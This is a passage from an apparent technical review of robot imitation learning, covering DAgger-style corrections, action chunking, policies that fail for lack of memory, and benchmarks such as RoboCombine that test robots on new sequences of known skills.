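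The people who operated the robots by remote control succeeded about 81% of the time on the same five tasks, almost exactly the average after HG-DAgger. This is what we'd expect if corrections can bring a policy up to the level of the people giving them but not much further. But the match is looser on individual tasks, and the improvement to 97.3% also involved more practice data. Two other methods that learned from rewards started from the same policies and reached only about 85%, so rewards don't guarantee a large gain. One of these methods used a single robot, and the other, a version of RECAP, had only one round of training.

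More robots helped, but larger fleets in this study also collected more data, because each robot practiced for the same amount of time. As the fleet grew, the gains from HG-DAgger leveled off on two tasks, and performance declined on a third. The researchers suggest that people could no longer properly watch and correct so many robots. Learning from successes kept improving with fleet size, although with only eight robots it made the policy worse on two tasks.

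People's corrections can also make reinforcement learning safer and faster. In *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025), practice with rewards raised success on four tasks from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts, and human help made learning a further 50% more efficient. People may correct some parts of a movement consistently and others haphazardly, so *BEE* (2026) keeps the policy close to the person's corrections where they agree and lets reinforcement learning decide where they vary. With the same amount of practice data, BEE averaged 91.2% success on four tasks, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other reinforcement-learning methods.

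### What feedback cannot repair

Some mistakes can't be corrected after they happen. Once a robot has dropped and broken a glass, no expert label for its next movement will undo the damage. As with Rajaraman and colleagues' dead ends, the learner has to get the earlier action right, and it learns no more about that action from expert queries than from demonstrations. A reward records that the glass broke, so the learner can find out which actions to avoid, but it may have to break several glasses first.

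Labels can also depend on information the learner doesn't have. Suppose a driver swerves left when they remember a cyclist behind a truck, but drives straight when there is no cyclist. If the two cases are equally common and the current image looks the same in both, a policy that sees only that image must disagree with the driver at least half the time on average. More labels of the same kind don't help, and a policy trained to minimize squared error would steer halfway between swerving and going straight. In Kelly and colleagues' formulas, the expert acts on the full state, while the learner acts on an observation.

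An overly simple policy class causes a similar problem even when the learner sees everything. If a linear function can't represent both normal driving and sharp recoveries, the learner has to compromise between them each time it trains on new labels. In both cases $\epsilon_N$ stays high however long training continues, so DAgger's bound guarantees little.

Labeling also takes a lot of human effort. The driver in the van example has to supply 2,250 labels per round. DAgger's guarantee for finite data requires on the order of $u^2T^2$ rounds, which is over 100 million with $u = 5$, ignoring constants. In Super Tux Kart, DAgger needed only 15 rounds of about 1,000 decisions, so this worst case is a poor guide to practice. But human attention still limits large fleets. Outcome labels take less effort because each attempt needs only one, though people also had to reset the scene in both RECAP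 and the 96-robot system.

Finally, feedback covers only the situations the robot encounters during practice. *Learning from Fleet Experience* tested its policies on two robots that had contributed no training data, but only on tasks the fleet had practiced. The kitchen robot always opens the drawer before picking up the cup, so DAgger will collect no labels for opening the drawer while holding the cup unless someone asks the robot to try it.

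## Failures caused by missing memory

A driver who swerves around a cyclist they remember but can no longer see is acting on information missing from the current image. Robots that imitate people routinely face milder versions of this problem. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that people demonstrating tasks remember what they were doing a moment ago, but most robot policies receive only the latest one or two camera frames. Much of the evidence on how this affects performance comes from research into why robots often do better when they check their cameras less often.

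### Action chunking

With *action chunking*, a policy predicts several actions from one observation and executes some or all of them before observing again. A robot that takes ten actions per second and executes eight per observation goes 0.8 seconds between observations. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) developed the technique in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, for a cheap two-armed robot that does delicate tasks such as inserting a battery. *Diffusion Policy* (2023) introduced it at about the same time, and almost every large robot policy since then has used it.

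The usual explanation, which Zhao and colleagues gave, is that chunking reduces compounding error by reducing the number of decisions. In a task of $T = 1{,}000$ steps, a robot that executes $k = 10$ actions after each observation makes only 100 decisions. A wrong decision can still spoil the rest of the task, but with a tenth as many decisions, the bound on the extra cost falls from $T^2\epsilon$ to about $T^2\epsilon/k$. This reduction requires $\epsilon$ to stay the same, but $\epsilon$ is now the chance that *any* of the ten actions is wrong. If that is ten times the chance for a single action, the bound does not fall.

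It is also surprising that observing less often can help imitation-learned robots, because robots that learn by reinforcement learning or plan with a model do best when they respond to new observations as quickly as possible. With imitation, success usually rises as the robot takes more actions between observations, then falls as it becomes too slow to correct its errors.

### Letting deviations fade

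Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) gave the compounding-error account a firmer basis in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. They consider systems like those of Simchowitz and colleagues, where a deviation dies away if left alone but can grow exponentially if the learner keeps responding to it wrongly. With chunking, the learner responds less often, so the deviation has time to die away between responses.

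Suppose a deviation halves at every step when left alone, but the robot's first action after each look wrongly triples it. If the robot looks at every step, the deviation triples at every step. If it executes three actions per look, the deviation triples once and then halves twice, so each chunk reduces it by a quarter. Even if each look multiplied the deviation by 100, chunks of eight actions would still shrink it, because seven halvings divide it by 128.

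The theorem assumes that the effects of any disturbance fade in this way. For two runs with states $x_t$ and $x'_t$ and actions $u_t$ and $u'_t$, this means

$$\|x_t - x'_t\| \le C\rho^{\,t-1}\|x_1 - x'_1\| + C\sum_{j=1}^{t-1}\rho^{\,t-1-j}\|u_j - u'_j\|$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\rho$ is between 0 and 1. The learner's policy must also be stable in the world as the learner implicitly models it, even if that model is wrong. If the chunks are then long enough, the learner's total squared deviation from the expert's path is at most a constant multiple of its error on the expert's data, however long the task is. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the system's constants. Predicting a long chunk isn't enough, because the robot also has to execute it without looking.

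Zhang and colleagues tested this on Tool Hang, a simulated task that requires precise insertion. Their expert was a neural network that received the full state and used no memory or randomness, so missing memory can't explain why executing slightly longer chunks greatly improved success with 100 demonstrations. But chunking severely hurt performance on HalfCheetah, a simulated running figure whose errors don't fade by themselves. Robot arms are often more stable because each action specifies a target position, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there.

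It is less clear how often real tasks meet the assumption. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, added a small error to one action and measured whether the resulting deviation grew or shrank while the robot finished the chunk. Across twelve simulated manipulation tasks, the result was unclear for most states. In the rest, the deviation grew more often than it shrank. Letting the policy observe again at every step rarely turned growth into clear shrinkage. The fading of errors is therefore unlikely to fully explain why chunking helps.

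### Pauses, counts and plans

An expert is *Markovian* if its actions depend only on the current observation, and *non-Markovian* if they also depend on earlier ones. People are non-Markovian demonstrators. They count repetitions, follow plans and pause to check their grip, and a single camera frame shows none of this.

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, by Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, gives the example of opening the bottom drawer of a cabinet. The person moves the robot's gripper to the handle, stops for several steps, perhaps to make sure of the grip, and then pulls. The images during the pause are nearly identical.

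Suppose the pause always lasts ten steps. The same image appears eleven times in each demonstration, ten times with the action "wait" and once with "pull". A memoryless policy that learns these frequencies perfectly pulls with probability 1/11 at each step. It pulls immediately 9% of the time, possibly before the gripper has closed, and is still waiting after 30 steps 6% of the time. A policy that always picks the most common action never pulls. More demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't change these numbers.

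Chunking can reproduce the pause if the robot looks just before it reaches the handle and its chunk is long enough to contain the whole pause and the start of the pull. In the researchers' data, a memoryless policy predicted the person's actions about as well as a policy using older images, except during the pause, around step 80 of the demonstration. When the memoryless policy controlled the robot, it went wrong at this point and ended up in unfamiliar states. This kind of failure looks like ordinary compounding error, but it starts because the policy has no memory.

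A memoryless copy can also fail without reaching an unfamiliar state. In another of the researchers' examples, an agent starts in a row of 1,000 positions and has to reach either end. The demonstrator picks left or right at random and keeps going, so it always arrives within 1,000 steps. The copy learns how often the demonstrator moved right from each position. Near the right end, the demonstrator usually moved right, because most runs that pass through started further left. In the middle the split is even, so the copy wanders back and forth. It reaches an end within 1,000 steps only about 86% of the time, even with unlimited data.

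If the policy also received its previous position as input, it could determine its direction of travel and copy the demonstrator exactly. Search would also work, since a planner given the goal could head for the nearer end.

### Acting on an old observation

Lazzati and colleagues tested whether chunking helps because it reduces the number of decisions. They trained networks to predict 20 actions at a time, then used the same networks in several ways. One was a *delayed policy*, which chooses a new action at every step, but from an observation several steps old. It makes as many decisions as a policy without chunking, so it should do no better if the benefit of chunking comes from making fewer decisions.

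The tests used simulated robot arms and human demonstrations, 50 per task in the Libero benchmark and 200 in Robomimic. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

| | One action per look | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
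| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero, using an observation a quarter of a second old helped about as much as chunking. The effect was largest on Libero-10, where a successful run took about 270 steps, compared with 110 to 140 in three other Libero suites. The network succeeded in 19.8% of Libero-10 runs when it acted on current images and more than four times as often when it acted on older ones, so the low rate didn't show that it was incapable of long tasks.

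Older images can carry information that the current one lacks. Suppose a policy receives each image ten steps late, and the image it receives now shows the gripper three steps short of the drawer handle. That image can show that the gripper reached the handle seven steps ago and should wait a little longer. On Libero-90, the best single image for predicting a person's action was the one from ten steps, or half a second, earlier. If people had acted only on what the current image showed, an older image couldn't have predicted their actions better.

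But hidden information explains only part of the benefit of chunking. Across the 90 tasks, there was little correlation between how much older images improved predictions and how much chunking improved success. Chunking helped greatly on some tasks even though older images predicted the person's actions only slightly better than the current image did.

Lazzati and colleagues argue that delay also reduces compounding error. They assume that the world responds smoothly to actions and that the policy responds smoothly to what it sees. If the robot is off course by $x$, its next action can then be wrong by up to $x$, which can put it off course by $2x$ one step later. After $T$ steps, an initial error of $\epsilon$ can grow to about $2^T\epsilon$. In a chunk of $k$ actions, all the actions respond to the deviation at the start, so each adds at most $x$, and the total is at most $(k+1)x$. The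 limit on the learner's loss therefore falls from the order of $2^T\epsilon$ to

$$(k+1)^{T/k}\,\epsilon$$

For 20 steps and chunks of ten, the worst-case growth factor is 121 instead of about a million. A policy with a delay of $k$ steps has the same worst-case factor, because it also responds to the robot's position before the latest errors accumulated. Using older observations is therefore enough to get the reduction, even without making fewer decisions. With a fixed $k$, the worst-case factor still grows exponentially with $T$.

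On Robomimic, a fixed delay recovered only part of the benefit of chunking. Lazzati and colleagues explain the remaining gap by comparing a chunking policy to an *ensemble*, a group of predictors that make different mistakes. The first action in a chunk relies on a fresh observation, the second on one that is a step old, and so on. In effect, the policy alternates between several predictors, so it doesn't depend on any one of them. To test this, they had the robot pick one of these delays at random at every step. Although successive actions no longer came from the same plan, this performed nearly as well as chunking on every task in the table and matched or beat it on three tasks with a real arm.

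It isn't clear why random delays work. Ensembles usually reduce error by averaging, but averaging the same predictions brought success on Tool Hang to only 42.2%, compared with 71.8% for random delays. Training five separate networks helped more than chunking alone, raising the best result on Transport from 12.6% to 41.5%. The findings depend on how often the robot acts. At 50 to 60 actions a second, delayed policies couldn't match chunking unless they executed short groups of about five actions.

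### Experts with and without hidden memory

To isolate the effect of memory, Zeng and colleagues wrote two versions of the same scripted expert, since human and scripted demonstrations differ in many other ways. In their simulated task, a robot arm picks up a table leg and screws it into a table top. One version chose its actions using only the current and previous states, which the learner could also see. The other followed a hidden plan that determined how its route shifted, how many steps it waited before moving on, and how many times it repeated its alignment movements.

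The learners took two frames as input and predicted 15 actions. Zeng and colleagues varied only how many of these the robot executed before observing again. With 200 demonstrations from the expert without hidden memory, observing after every action worked best. With 200 from the expert with hidden memory, executing an intermediate number of actions between observations worked best, as it did with human demonstrations. In three other simulated tasks, observing after every action also became the best choice when memoryless demonstrations replaced human ones.

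The failures at short execution lengths fit this explanation. The robot often lined up the table leg again and again but never inserted it. Each movement reasonably copied something the expert had done, but the policy couldn't determine from two frames how many times it had already tried. A memoryless policy can also loop indefinitely between two demonstrations if one goes from position A to position B and the other goes from B to A. Executing a chunk longer than the loop carries the robot past the point where it would have turned back.

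Zeng and colleagues then tried to reduce compounding error directly, first by adding demonstrations. If compounding error were the main reason for chunking, reducing it should have made frequent observations more useful. With only 100 demonstrations, even learners that copied the memoryless expert did best with four actions per observation, so compounding error did matter at that scale. From 200 to 1,000 demonstrations, the best number of actions per observation changed only slightly for either expert.

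They also ran three rounds of HG-DAgger, each with 40 corrections, separately for five execution lengths. The results shifted slightly in favor of shorter lengths for the memoryless expert, but did not shift noticeably for the expert with hidden memory. The corrections repaired missed insertions and failed screwing movements, but the robot still got stuck in repeated alignments. The expert also used its hidden memory when giving corrections, so the new labels were as ambiguous as the old ones.

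These results conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that chunking helped on Tool Hang even with a memoryless expert. Zeng and colleagues suggest that Zhang and colleagues trained on too little data, only 50 or 100 demonstrations. The conflict might also arise because the Tool Hang expert succeeded only about 70% of the time, and keeping only its successful runs can make the actions in the data depend on the past, even if the expert's own choices didn't. Zeng and colleagues' results with 100 demonstrations support the first explanation, but they didn't test either explanation on Tool Hang, and they studied data size and corrections on only one task.

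The amount of data may also explain why Lazzati and colleagues, whose Libero tasks had only 50 demonstrations each, found so little correlation between hidden information and the benefit of chunking. In a separate test on Libero-90, the advantage of chunking over looking at every step shrank from 39 percentage points with 10 demonstrations per task to 20 points with 50. Chunking seems to help partly by limiting compounding error when data is scarce, but with more data it may mainly make up for missing memory.

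### Giving the policy a longer history

If chunking makes up for missing memory, a policy with a longer history should need less of it. Zeng and colleagues trained policies on 200 human demonstrations of the table task with between 2 and 20 frames of history. The robot did best with six actions between observations when it had 2 frames of history, and with only one or two when it had 16 or 20. The same pattern appeared in the other simulated tasks. These policies are still reactive, since even 20 frames cover only two seconds at ten frames a second.

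With 1,000 demonstrations from the scripted expert that had hidden memory, the best policies used 12 to 20 frames, executed fewer than four actions per look, and succeeded 93.2% of the time. The best two-frame policy executed six actions per look and succeeded 90.6% of the time. With 500 trials per setting, this 2.6-point gap could be due to chance. The change in the best number of actions per look is stronger evidence because it recurred across tasks.

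Two tests on real robots showed larger differences. In one, the robot had to tip exactly one pill out of a bottle, so it had to stop as soon as the pill fell. When it looked after every two actions, it succeeded in 50% of attempts with two frames and 90% with eight. Looking after every eight actions instead raised the two-frame policy to 75% but lowered the eight-frame policy to 60%. In the other test, the robot had to slide a slip of paper into a small bag, and the best result was 85% with eight frames and 80% with two. Each figure comes from only 20 attempts.

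A longer history can make a policy worse. Success fell in both real tasks when the history grew from eight frames to twelve. A longer history gives the policy more patterns to learn that hold in the demonstrations but mislead it in use, as with the car that learned to keep braking because it had just braked. *BPP* (2026) found that policies given a plain history learned such patterns, and that training them to predict longer chunks reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Lazzati and colleagues report that history-based policies usually perform very poorly, and suggest that these policies need far more data. Zeng and colleagues are more optimistic, but with 200 demonstrations from their scripted expert, long-history policies still did worse when they looked very often. Fixing a memory failure may therefore require both a longer history and more data, although more data alone won't help if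 the policy can't see the relevant past.

### When the task itself requires memory

A robot that opens a drawer doesn't need to copy the person's pause exactly, as long as it grips the handle and pulls. Other tasks can't be done without information from the past. *Skills in Weights, Memory in Code* (2026) defines a task as *memory-dependent* if the expert's action depends on the history $h_t$ through some fact $z_t$ that the current observation $o_t$ doesn't reveal:

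$$\pi^*(a_t \mid h_t) = \pi^*(a_t \mid o_t, z_t)$$

For example, $z_t$ might be the number of times the robot has repeated a movement, or a cue it saw once that has since disappeared.

*MemoryVAM* (2026) tested real robots on tasks that require memory. One task was to pick up a toy a set number of times, and another was a shell game in which the robot had to track a hidden object. A policy with memory averaged 78.0% success across five settings, while a memoryless policy's performance collapsed when its observations didn't show how far the task had progressed. Many older benchmarks wouldn't have exposed this failure because, according to *RoboMME* (2026), most of them rarely require memory, and policies that use only the current observation already score well on them.

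Search can't replace memory in these tasks. Suppose the kitchen robot has to salt a soup once, and salted soup looks the same as unsalted soup. A planner that sees only the current image could predict perfectly what a spoonful of salt would do to either soup, but it couldn't determine which one was in the pot. A memoryless policy couldn't either, even with more demonstrations.

A cooking robot needs a record of whether it has added the salt. *Skills in Weights, Memory in Code* describes a system that leaves the policy memoryless, keeps this record outside it, and supplies the record when the policy chooses an action. The system learns from its own attempts how to keep the record, using feedback on which stages succeeded, so it doesn't need expert labels for those attempts or demonstrations of every possible history.

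## New combinations of known skills in robots

A robot that keeps a record of whether it has salted the soup may still fail if it has to add the salt at an unusual point in the recipe. It has practiced the movement many times, but now a lid may be where the salt normally is, and the arm may start out stretched over the stove. A *composition* is an ordered sequence of skills, and it is novel if training contained the skills but not that sequence. Current robot policies do badly on novel compositions, often much worse than their success on the separate skills would suggest.

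### A shift caused by the task

In Ross and Bagnell's analysis, the learner does the same task as the expert, so it reaches unfamiliar states only through its own mistakes. Combining known skills in a new way causes a second covariate shift, even if the robot makes no mistakes. Suppose every demonstration of picking up a cup begins with the arm folded back and the drawer closed. If the robot has to open the drawer first, then even if it does so perfectly, it will start reaching for the cup from an unfamiliar state, with its arm at the drawer handle and the open drawer in view.

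A *handoff state* is the situation that one skill leaves behind and the next must start from. The two shifts combine in this state. If the robot opens the drawer too roughly and knocks the cup over, the next skill must start with a drawer that is open because of the task and a cup that has fallen because of the mistake.

We can write the two shifts as separate terms. Let $p_j$ be the distribution of states from which skill $j$ starts in training. Let $h_i$ be the distribution of states that the expert leaves after skill $i$, and $\hat h_i$ the distribution that the learner leaves. The *total variation distance*, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, so it lies between 0 and 1. If the learner fails at skill $j$ with probability $q_j$ from its training starts, its chance of failing after skill $i$ is at most

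$$q_j + \mathrm{TV}(p_j, h_i) + \mathrm{TV}(h_i, \hat h_i)$$

The first distance measures the shift caused by the task, and the second measures the shift caused by the learner. If skill $j$ always followed skill $i$ in training, the first distance is zero. With $q_j = 5\%$ and a second distance of 0.1, the robot then fails at most 15% of the time. If the handoff states never occur among the training starts, the first distance is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. The robot might still succeed, because a network can respond correctly to a state absent from its training data.

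There are far fewer handoffs between skills than sequences of skills. With 50 skills there are $50^5$, or about 312 million, sequences of five steps, but only 2,500 ordered pairs of adjacent skills, including pairs that repeat a skill. Each five-step sequence contains four pairs, so 625 well-chosen sequences, or one in 500,000, could include every pair once. If a skill's starting state depended only on the skill before it, training on these sequences could prepare a robot for all the others, which weakens premise 3 of the novelty argument. In practice, earlier steps also matter, because a drawer that the robot opened at step one is still open at step four. There are 125,000 ordered triples of skills, and even a single pair can produce many different handoff states.

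### The RoboCombine benchmark

*Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced RoboCombine, a benchmark that tests these handoffs directly. Policies learn 50 single skills from demonstrations on a simulated two-armed robot, and no demonstration contains two of the benchmark's skills in a row. The policies are then tested on 19 two-stage tasks. In 15 tasks, the robot moves or arranges two sets of objects, for example placing a cup on a coaster and then bread in a basket. The other four end with turning a switch. Each policy attempts each task 20 times, for a total of 380 attempts, and an attempt succeeds only if the robot completes both skills in the right order.

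A robot could fail such a task by choosing the wrong skill, switching skills at the wrong moment, or being unable to carry out the right skill from where it is. Zhang and colleagues can control the order of the skills, the switching time and the policy independently. Normally, a language model splits the instruction into skills, and a small network uses camera images to estimate how close the current skill is to completion. The researchers can replace the language model's list with the correct order, and the network's signal with the correct switching time. Any remaining failures then come from carrying out the skills.

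The researchers first tried training on complete sequences. They took a policy that had already learned the single skills and trained it further on a mixture of single skills and a limited set of combinations. It then succeeded on 40.0% of attempts at the combinations it had trained on, 15.0% at new combinations that partly overlapped with them, and 4.4% at combinations with no overlap. The researchers don't name the model behind these figures. They interpret the decline as a sign that the policy memorized whole sequences. But the policy also failed on 60% of attempts at the combinations it had trained on, so memorization can't be its only problem.

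They then tested four models that had learned only single skills. The table gives success rates in percent. The single-skill averages come from earlier tests of the same models, in scenes without added variation.

| | Single skills | Order and timing supplied | Order supplied | Whole instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motus | 88.7 | 19.7 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Fast-WAM | 91.9 | 6.1 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| LingBot-VLA | 86.5 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
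| π0.5 | 82.7 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The best model, Motus, completed 19.7% of its attempts with the correct order and timing. If its two skills had succeeded independently at their usual average rate, it would have completed about 79%. Supplying the switching time as well as the order raised its success rate by only 2.3 percentage points, which could easily be chance ($p \approx 0.44$). Performance on single skills was also a poor predictor of success at combining them. Fast-WAM had the highest single-skill average but completed less than a third as many combinations as Motus.

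Success depended on which skills were paired. Motus put bread in a basket and then turned a switch in 35% of its attempts, but it never completed the pair when the first skill was instead placing a container, a fan or a phone. Some of these failures may have occurred during the first skill, but when Zhang and colleagues looked only at attempts in which the first skill had succeeded, they still found that the same second skill could work after one skill and fail after another.

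### Training from more varied starting states

If unfamiliar handoff states cause the failures, training each skill from similar states should help. The researchers collected states from the late stages of successful single-skill demonstrations, when objects have moved and the gripper is away from its usual starting position. For each skill, they kept the states from which the skill could still be performed and generated new demonstrations from there. They trained π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, on equal parts new and ordinary demonstrations. The training demonstrations still never contained two benchmark skills in sequence.

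They compared this method with two others. One varied the starting states at random, regardless of which states were likely after a real skill. The other left the policy unchanged but moved the robot back to its usual starting position between the two skills, leaving the objects where they were. The figures below are for π0.5 with the correct order and timing. The success rates measure how many of the 380 attempts got past each stage.

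| | First skill completed | Both completed | Success rate | Success after the first skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 133 | 10 | 2.63% | 7.5% |
| Random variation | 128 | 16 | 4.21% | 12.5% |
| Robot reset | 121 | 36 | 9.47% | 29.8% |
| States from demonstrations | 173 | 69 | 18.16% | 39.9% |

Resetting the robot roughly quadrupled its chance of completing the second skill once it had completed the first, so the robot's own position was a large part of the problem. Training on states from demonstrations worked even better, presumably because it also prepared the policy for displaced objects, and it didn't require resetting the robot. It raised the number of tasks with at least one success from 8 to 17 out of 19.

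Random variation worked poorly, much as Laskey and colleagues found that injected noise worked well if it matched the learner's likely errors and badly if it was equal in every direction. Many random starting states are physically unrealistic or unlike any state in which a previous skill would end. As with DAgger, the useful data come from the states the robot will reach, but here the researchers estimated those states from existing demonstrations without running the learner.

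The real-robot tests also used π0.5. The robot learned 16 single skills, such as opening a drawer, moving a persimmon and pressing a button, and then attempted 13 sequences of two to five steps, five times each. The scores measure average progress, not success rates. In a two-step task, for example, completing the first step earns 0.5 and switching to the second earns 0.7.

After training on four complete sequences, π0.5 averaged 0.35 across all 13 tasks when it received the whole instruction at once. It scored about 0.57 on the trained sequences, 0.41 on those that partly overlapped with them, and 0.05 on the rest. It averaged 0.75 when it had no training on complete sequences but was given the correct order and timing. Training from more varied starts raised this to 0.80.

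That last gain is small and comes from only five attempts per task, so it is weak evidence that the repair works on real robots. The repair also had less room to help, because π0.5 already succeeded at most handoffs. The real-robot skills all used the same small workspace, with one drawer, a few plates and two buttons, which may have made the handoff states less unfamiliar than in simulation.

### When the scene overrides the instruction

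*Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) uses a task with only one step, so handoff states can't explain a failure. A robot was told which of five objects on a simulated table to grasp. During training, each object appeared in three of the table's five regions. In the test, it appeared in one of the other two, so the robot had seen every object and reached into every region, but had not encountered that object in that region.

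SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, succeeded in 44% of attempts with the familiar pairings and in none with the new ones. The gripper ended up within 5 centimeters of the right object in 100% of familiar cases and 2% of new ones. Yet the share of attempts in which it grasped any object fell only from 57% to 31%, so the robot could still grasp but went to the wrong place. The model had apparently learned where each object usually was instead of what it looked like, because location had worked well enough in training.

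More data of the same kind might not fix this. In a version of the task with objects placed anywhere on the table, SmolVLA succeeded in 2% of attempts with 100,000 demonstrations, no better than with 10,000.

In *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) found a similar shortcut in two-step tasks. Their robots had to pick up a cube in one of four colors and place it on a plate in one of the same four colors. The demonstrations covered only the four matching combinations. After standard training, three vision-language-action models succeeded on at least 98% of attempts at the matching combinations, but on only 1% to 8% at the 12 mixed ones. When told to put a blue cube on the green plate, π0.5 on a real robot picked up the correct cube but put it on the blue plate. In the demonstrations, a gripper holding a blue cube always went to the blue plate, so the policy could ignore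 the plate named in the instruction without making an error in training.

Giving the policy one instruction at a time did not solve this. Models trained on separate picking and placing segments, then given each instruction in turn, had success rates of only 13% to 26% on the mixed combinations. With a third skill, pressing a colored button, the rate was below 6%.

CRAFT keeps a camera image from a demonstration but changes the instruction, for example to name the green plate instead of the blue one. No action was recorded for this mismatched pair, but other recordings show the robot placing the green cube on the green plate. CRAFT makes the network represent the required skill separately from the image. It combines the skill representation from the mismatched pair with an image from one of those other recordings, and trains the network to produce the action recorded with that image. The instruction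 then has to determine which skill the robot carries out.

The method raised success on the mixed combinations to between 64% and 84% in simulation, without any new demonstrations. On the real robot, π0.5 improved from 9 to 43 successes in 60 attempts. The method assumes that every task follows the same pattern, such as pick and then place, so these results don't show that a robot can learn to perform skills in a new order.

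A change of order can produce the same kind of failure. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *LiLo-VLA*, trained π0.5 on complete demonstrations of six multi-step tasks. It succeeded in 83% of attempts when the order was the same as in training, but in none when they changed the order in the instruction. It often followed the old order instead. Its average progress was also 0%, which means it didn't begin with the right step and failed before reaching a handoff.

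Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, taught π0.5 two real-world tasks: putting items into a storage box and closing it, and putting a vegetable on a plate. It did well when it received the second instruction after finishing the first task, but it failed in all 20 attempts when one prompt contained both instructions. In 12 of these it did the wrong task or switched at the wrong time, and in the other 8 it handled the wrong object or put an object in the wrong place. Typically, it didn't move on to the second instruction and tried to put everything into the storage box, including the vegetable.

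Xu and colleagues blame the way such models learn. Thousands of images in a demonstration share one instruction, and the scene alone usually reveals that instruction, so a newly added action network learns to rely on the images. They therefore train this network first on images and actions without language, so that it learns the possible movements, and then add instructions that select among them. Their policy completed 13 of the 20 combined tasks, but its architecture and training data also differed from those of π0.5, so this comparison alone doesn't show how much the order of training contributed. In their simulated pick-and-place tests, however, adding the first stage improved most versions of their model.

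These results make RoboCombine harder to interpret. A robot may do the wrong thing at a handoff because the state is too unfamiliar for it to carry out the intended skill, or because the state is so familiar that it carries out the skill that usually comes next instead. Varied starting states could help with both problems, since they make more states familiar and make the scene a less reliable guide to which skill comes next.

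### Longer sequences

A test in *GraphPoint* (Luo and Wang, 2026) shows the handoff problem especially clearly. Luo and Wang trained π0.5 on single tasks with three objects, then had it attempt three tasks in a row, telling it when to switch. One sequence was to put a wine bottle on a stove, cream cheese to the right of a plate, and a bowl on a cabinet. π0.5 succeeded at these tasks 100%, 97% and 100% of the time when it did them separately, but it never completed the second when it did them in sequence. Across six such sequences, it completed the first task in about 97% of attempts and the second in none.

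GraphPoint, the researchers' own policy, completed all three steps in 50.8% of attempts under the same conditions. It represents the gripper, the object and the target as separate groups of points and measures their positions relative to the gripper, so if the arm and the objects have all shifted by the same amount since the last step, the policy receives the same numbers as before. How unfamiliar a handoff state is therefore depends partly on how the policy represents it. On single tasks with new combinations of object and destination, measuring positions relative to the camera instead reduced success from 80% to 25%. GraphPoint completed 82.5% of sequences when all three steps were familiar, but only 5% of attempts at the one sequence in which two steps were themselves new combinations.

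LiLo-VLA instead makes handoff states more like the starting states seen in training. Before each skill, a motion planner finds a collision-free path and brings the gripper to a standard position relative to the next object. A learned policy then takes over. Its only images come from a camera on the robot's wrist, with irrelevant objects blacked out. The system checks the result and tries again if the skill has failed. If the robot might have dropped an object, the system goes back to the step where the robot picked it up.

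On the six reordered tasks that π0.5 always failed, LiLo-VLA succeeded in 85% of attempts. On longer tasks of 9, 10 and 16 skills, each in three different orders, it averaged 44%, while π0.5 and another end-to-end model scored zero. These results come from simulation and depend on knowing exactly where the objects are. On a real robot, the system averaged 85% on tasks of up to eight skills, with five attempts per task and a person judging whether each skill had succeeded.

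Without the retry mechanism, LiLo-VLA never completed any of the longer tasks. If each of 16 skills succeeds 90% of the time, a robot without retries completes all of them in about 19% of attempts. One retry per skill raises each skill's success rate to 99% and the whole task's to 85%, provided that a failure leaves the skill no harder than before. The motion planner helps meet this condition by returning the gripper to its standard position. Even with retries, LiLo-VLA completed none of the longer tasks if it lacked the planner or didn't black out irrelevant objects.

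LiLo-VLA is not purely reactive, because its motion planner searches for a path at run time. The researchers supplied the order of the skills, so the system does not search for it.

Doing subtasks in the right order helps little if the robot performs each one poorly. *CoT-WAM* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested Fast-WAM on two sets of 16 kitchen tasks, each with several subtasks. Even when a scheduler with access to the simulator's internal state told it which subtask to do next, Fast-WAM succeeded in only 5.6% of attempts on one set and 2.7% on the other. The paper's own system, in which a vision-language model learns to pass guidance to the controller, reached 20.4% and 25.4%. It also succeeded at single skills 29.6% of the time, against Fast-WAM's 16.5%, so better planning may account for only part of the improvement. The second set is called "unseen", but Fast-WAM's skill training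 included segments from both sets.

BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of simulated household activities, is harder still. Its tasks, such as cooking hot dogs or tidying a bedroom, require a robot to move around a home and complete many skills in sequence. *Behavior-Skill* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the best result reported by August 2026 as 31.4%, citing a technical report by the robotics company Galaxea.

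Ma and colleagues also measured how well the policies perform each skill when earlier mistakes can't affect them. They restored the simulator to the state that a human operator had reached just before each skill, then let the policy attempt that skill alone. The policies had trained on other demonstrations of the same 50 tasks, so the combinations of skills were not new. π0.5 still completed only 48.4% of the skills in an average task, and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 completed 42.5%. Neither earlier mistakes nor new combinations can explain much of this failure. The policies were bad at some skills, especially opening and closing lids, picking things up and pouring.

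Skills with the same label could also be easy in one task and hard in another. A version of π0.5 trained on 12 of the tasks opened doors successfully 78% of the time when cooking hot dogs but 9% of the time when making microwave popcorn. A benchmark that counts both as "open door" may therefore overestimate how much of a new combination the robot already knows.

### Failures before the first handoff

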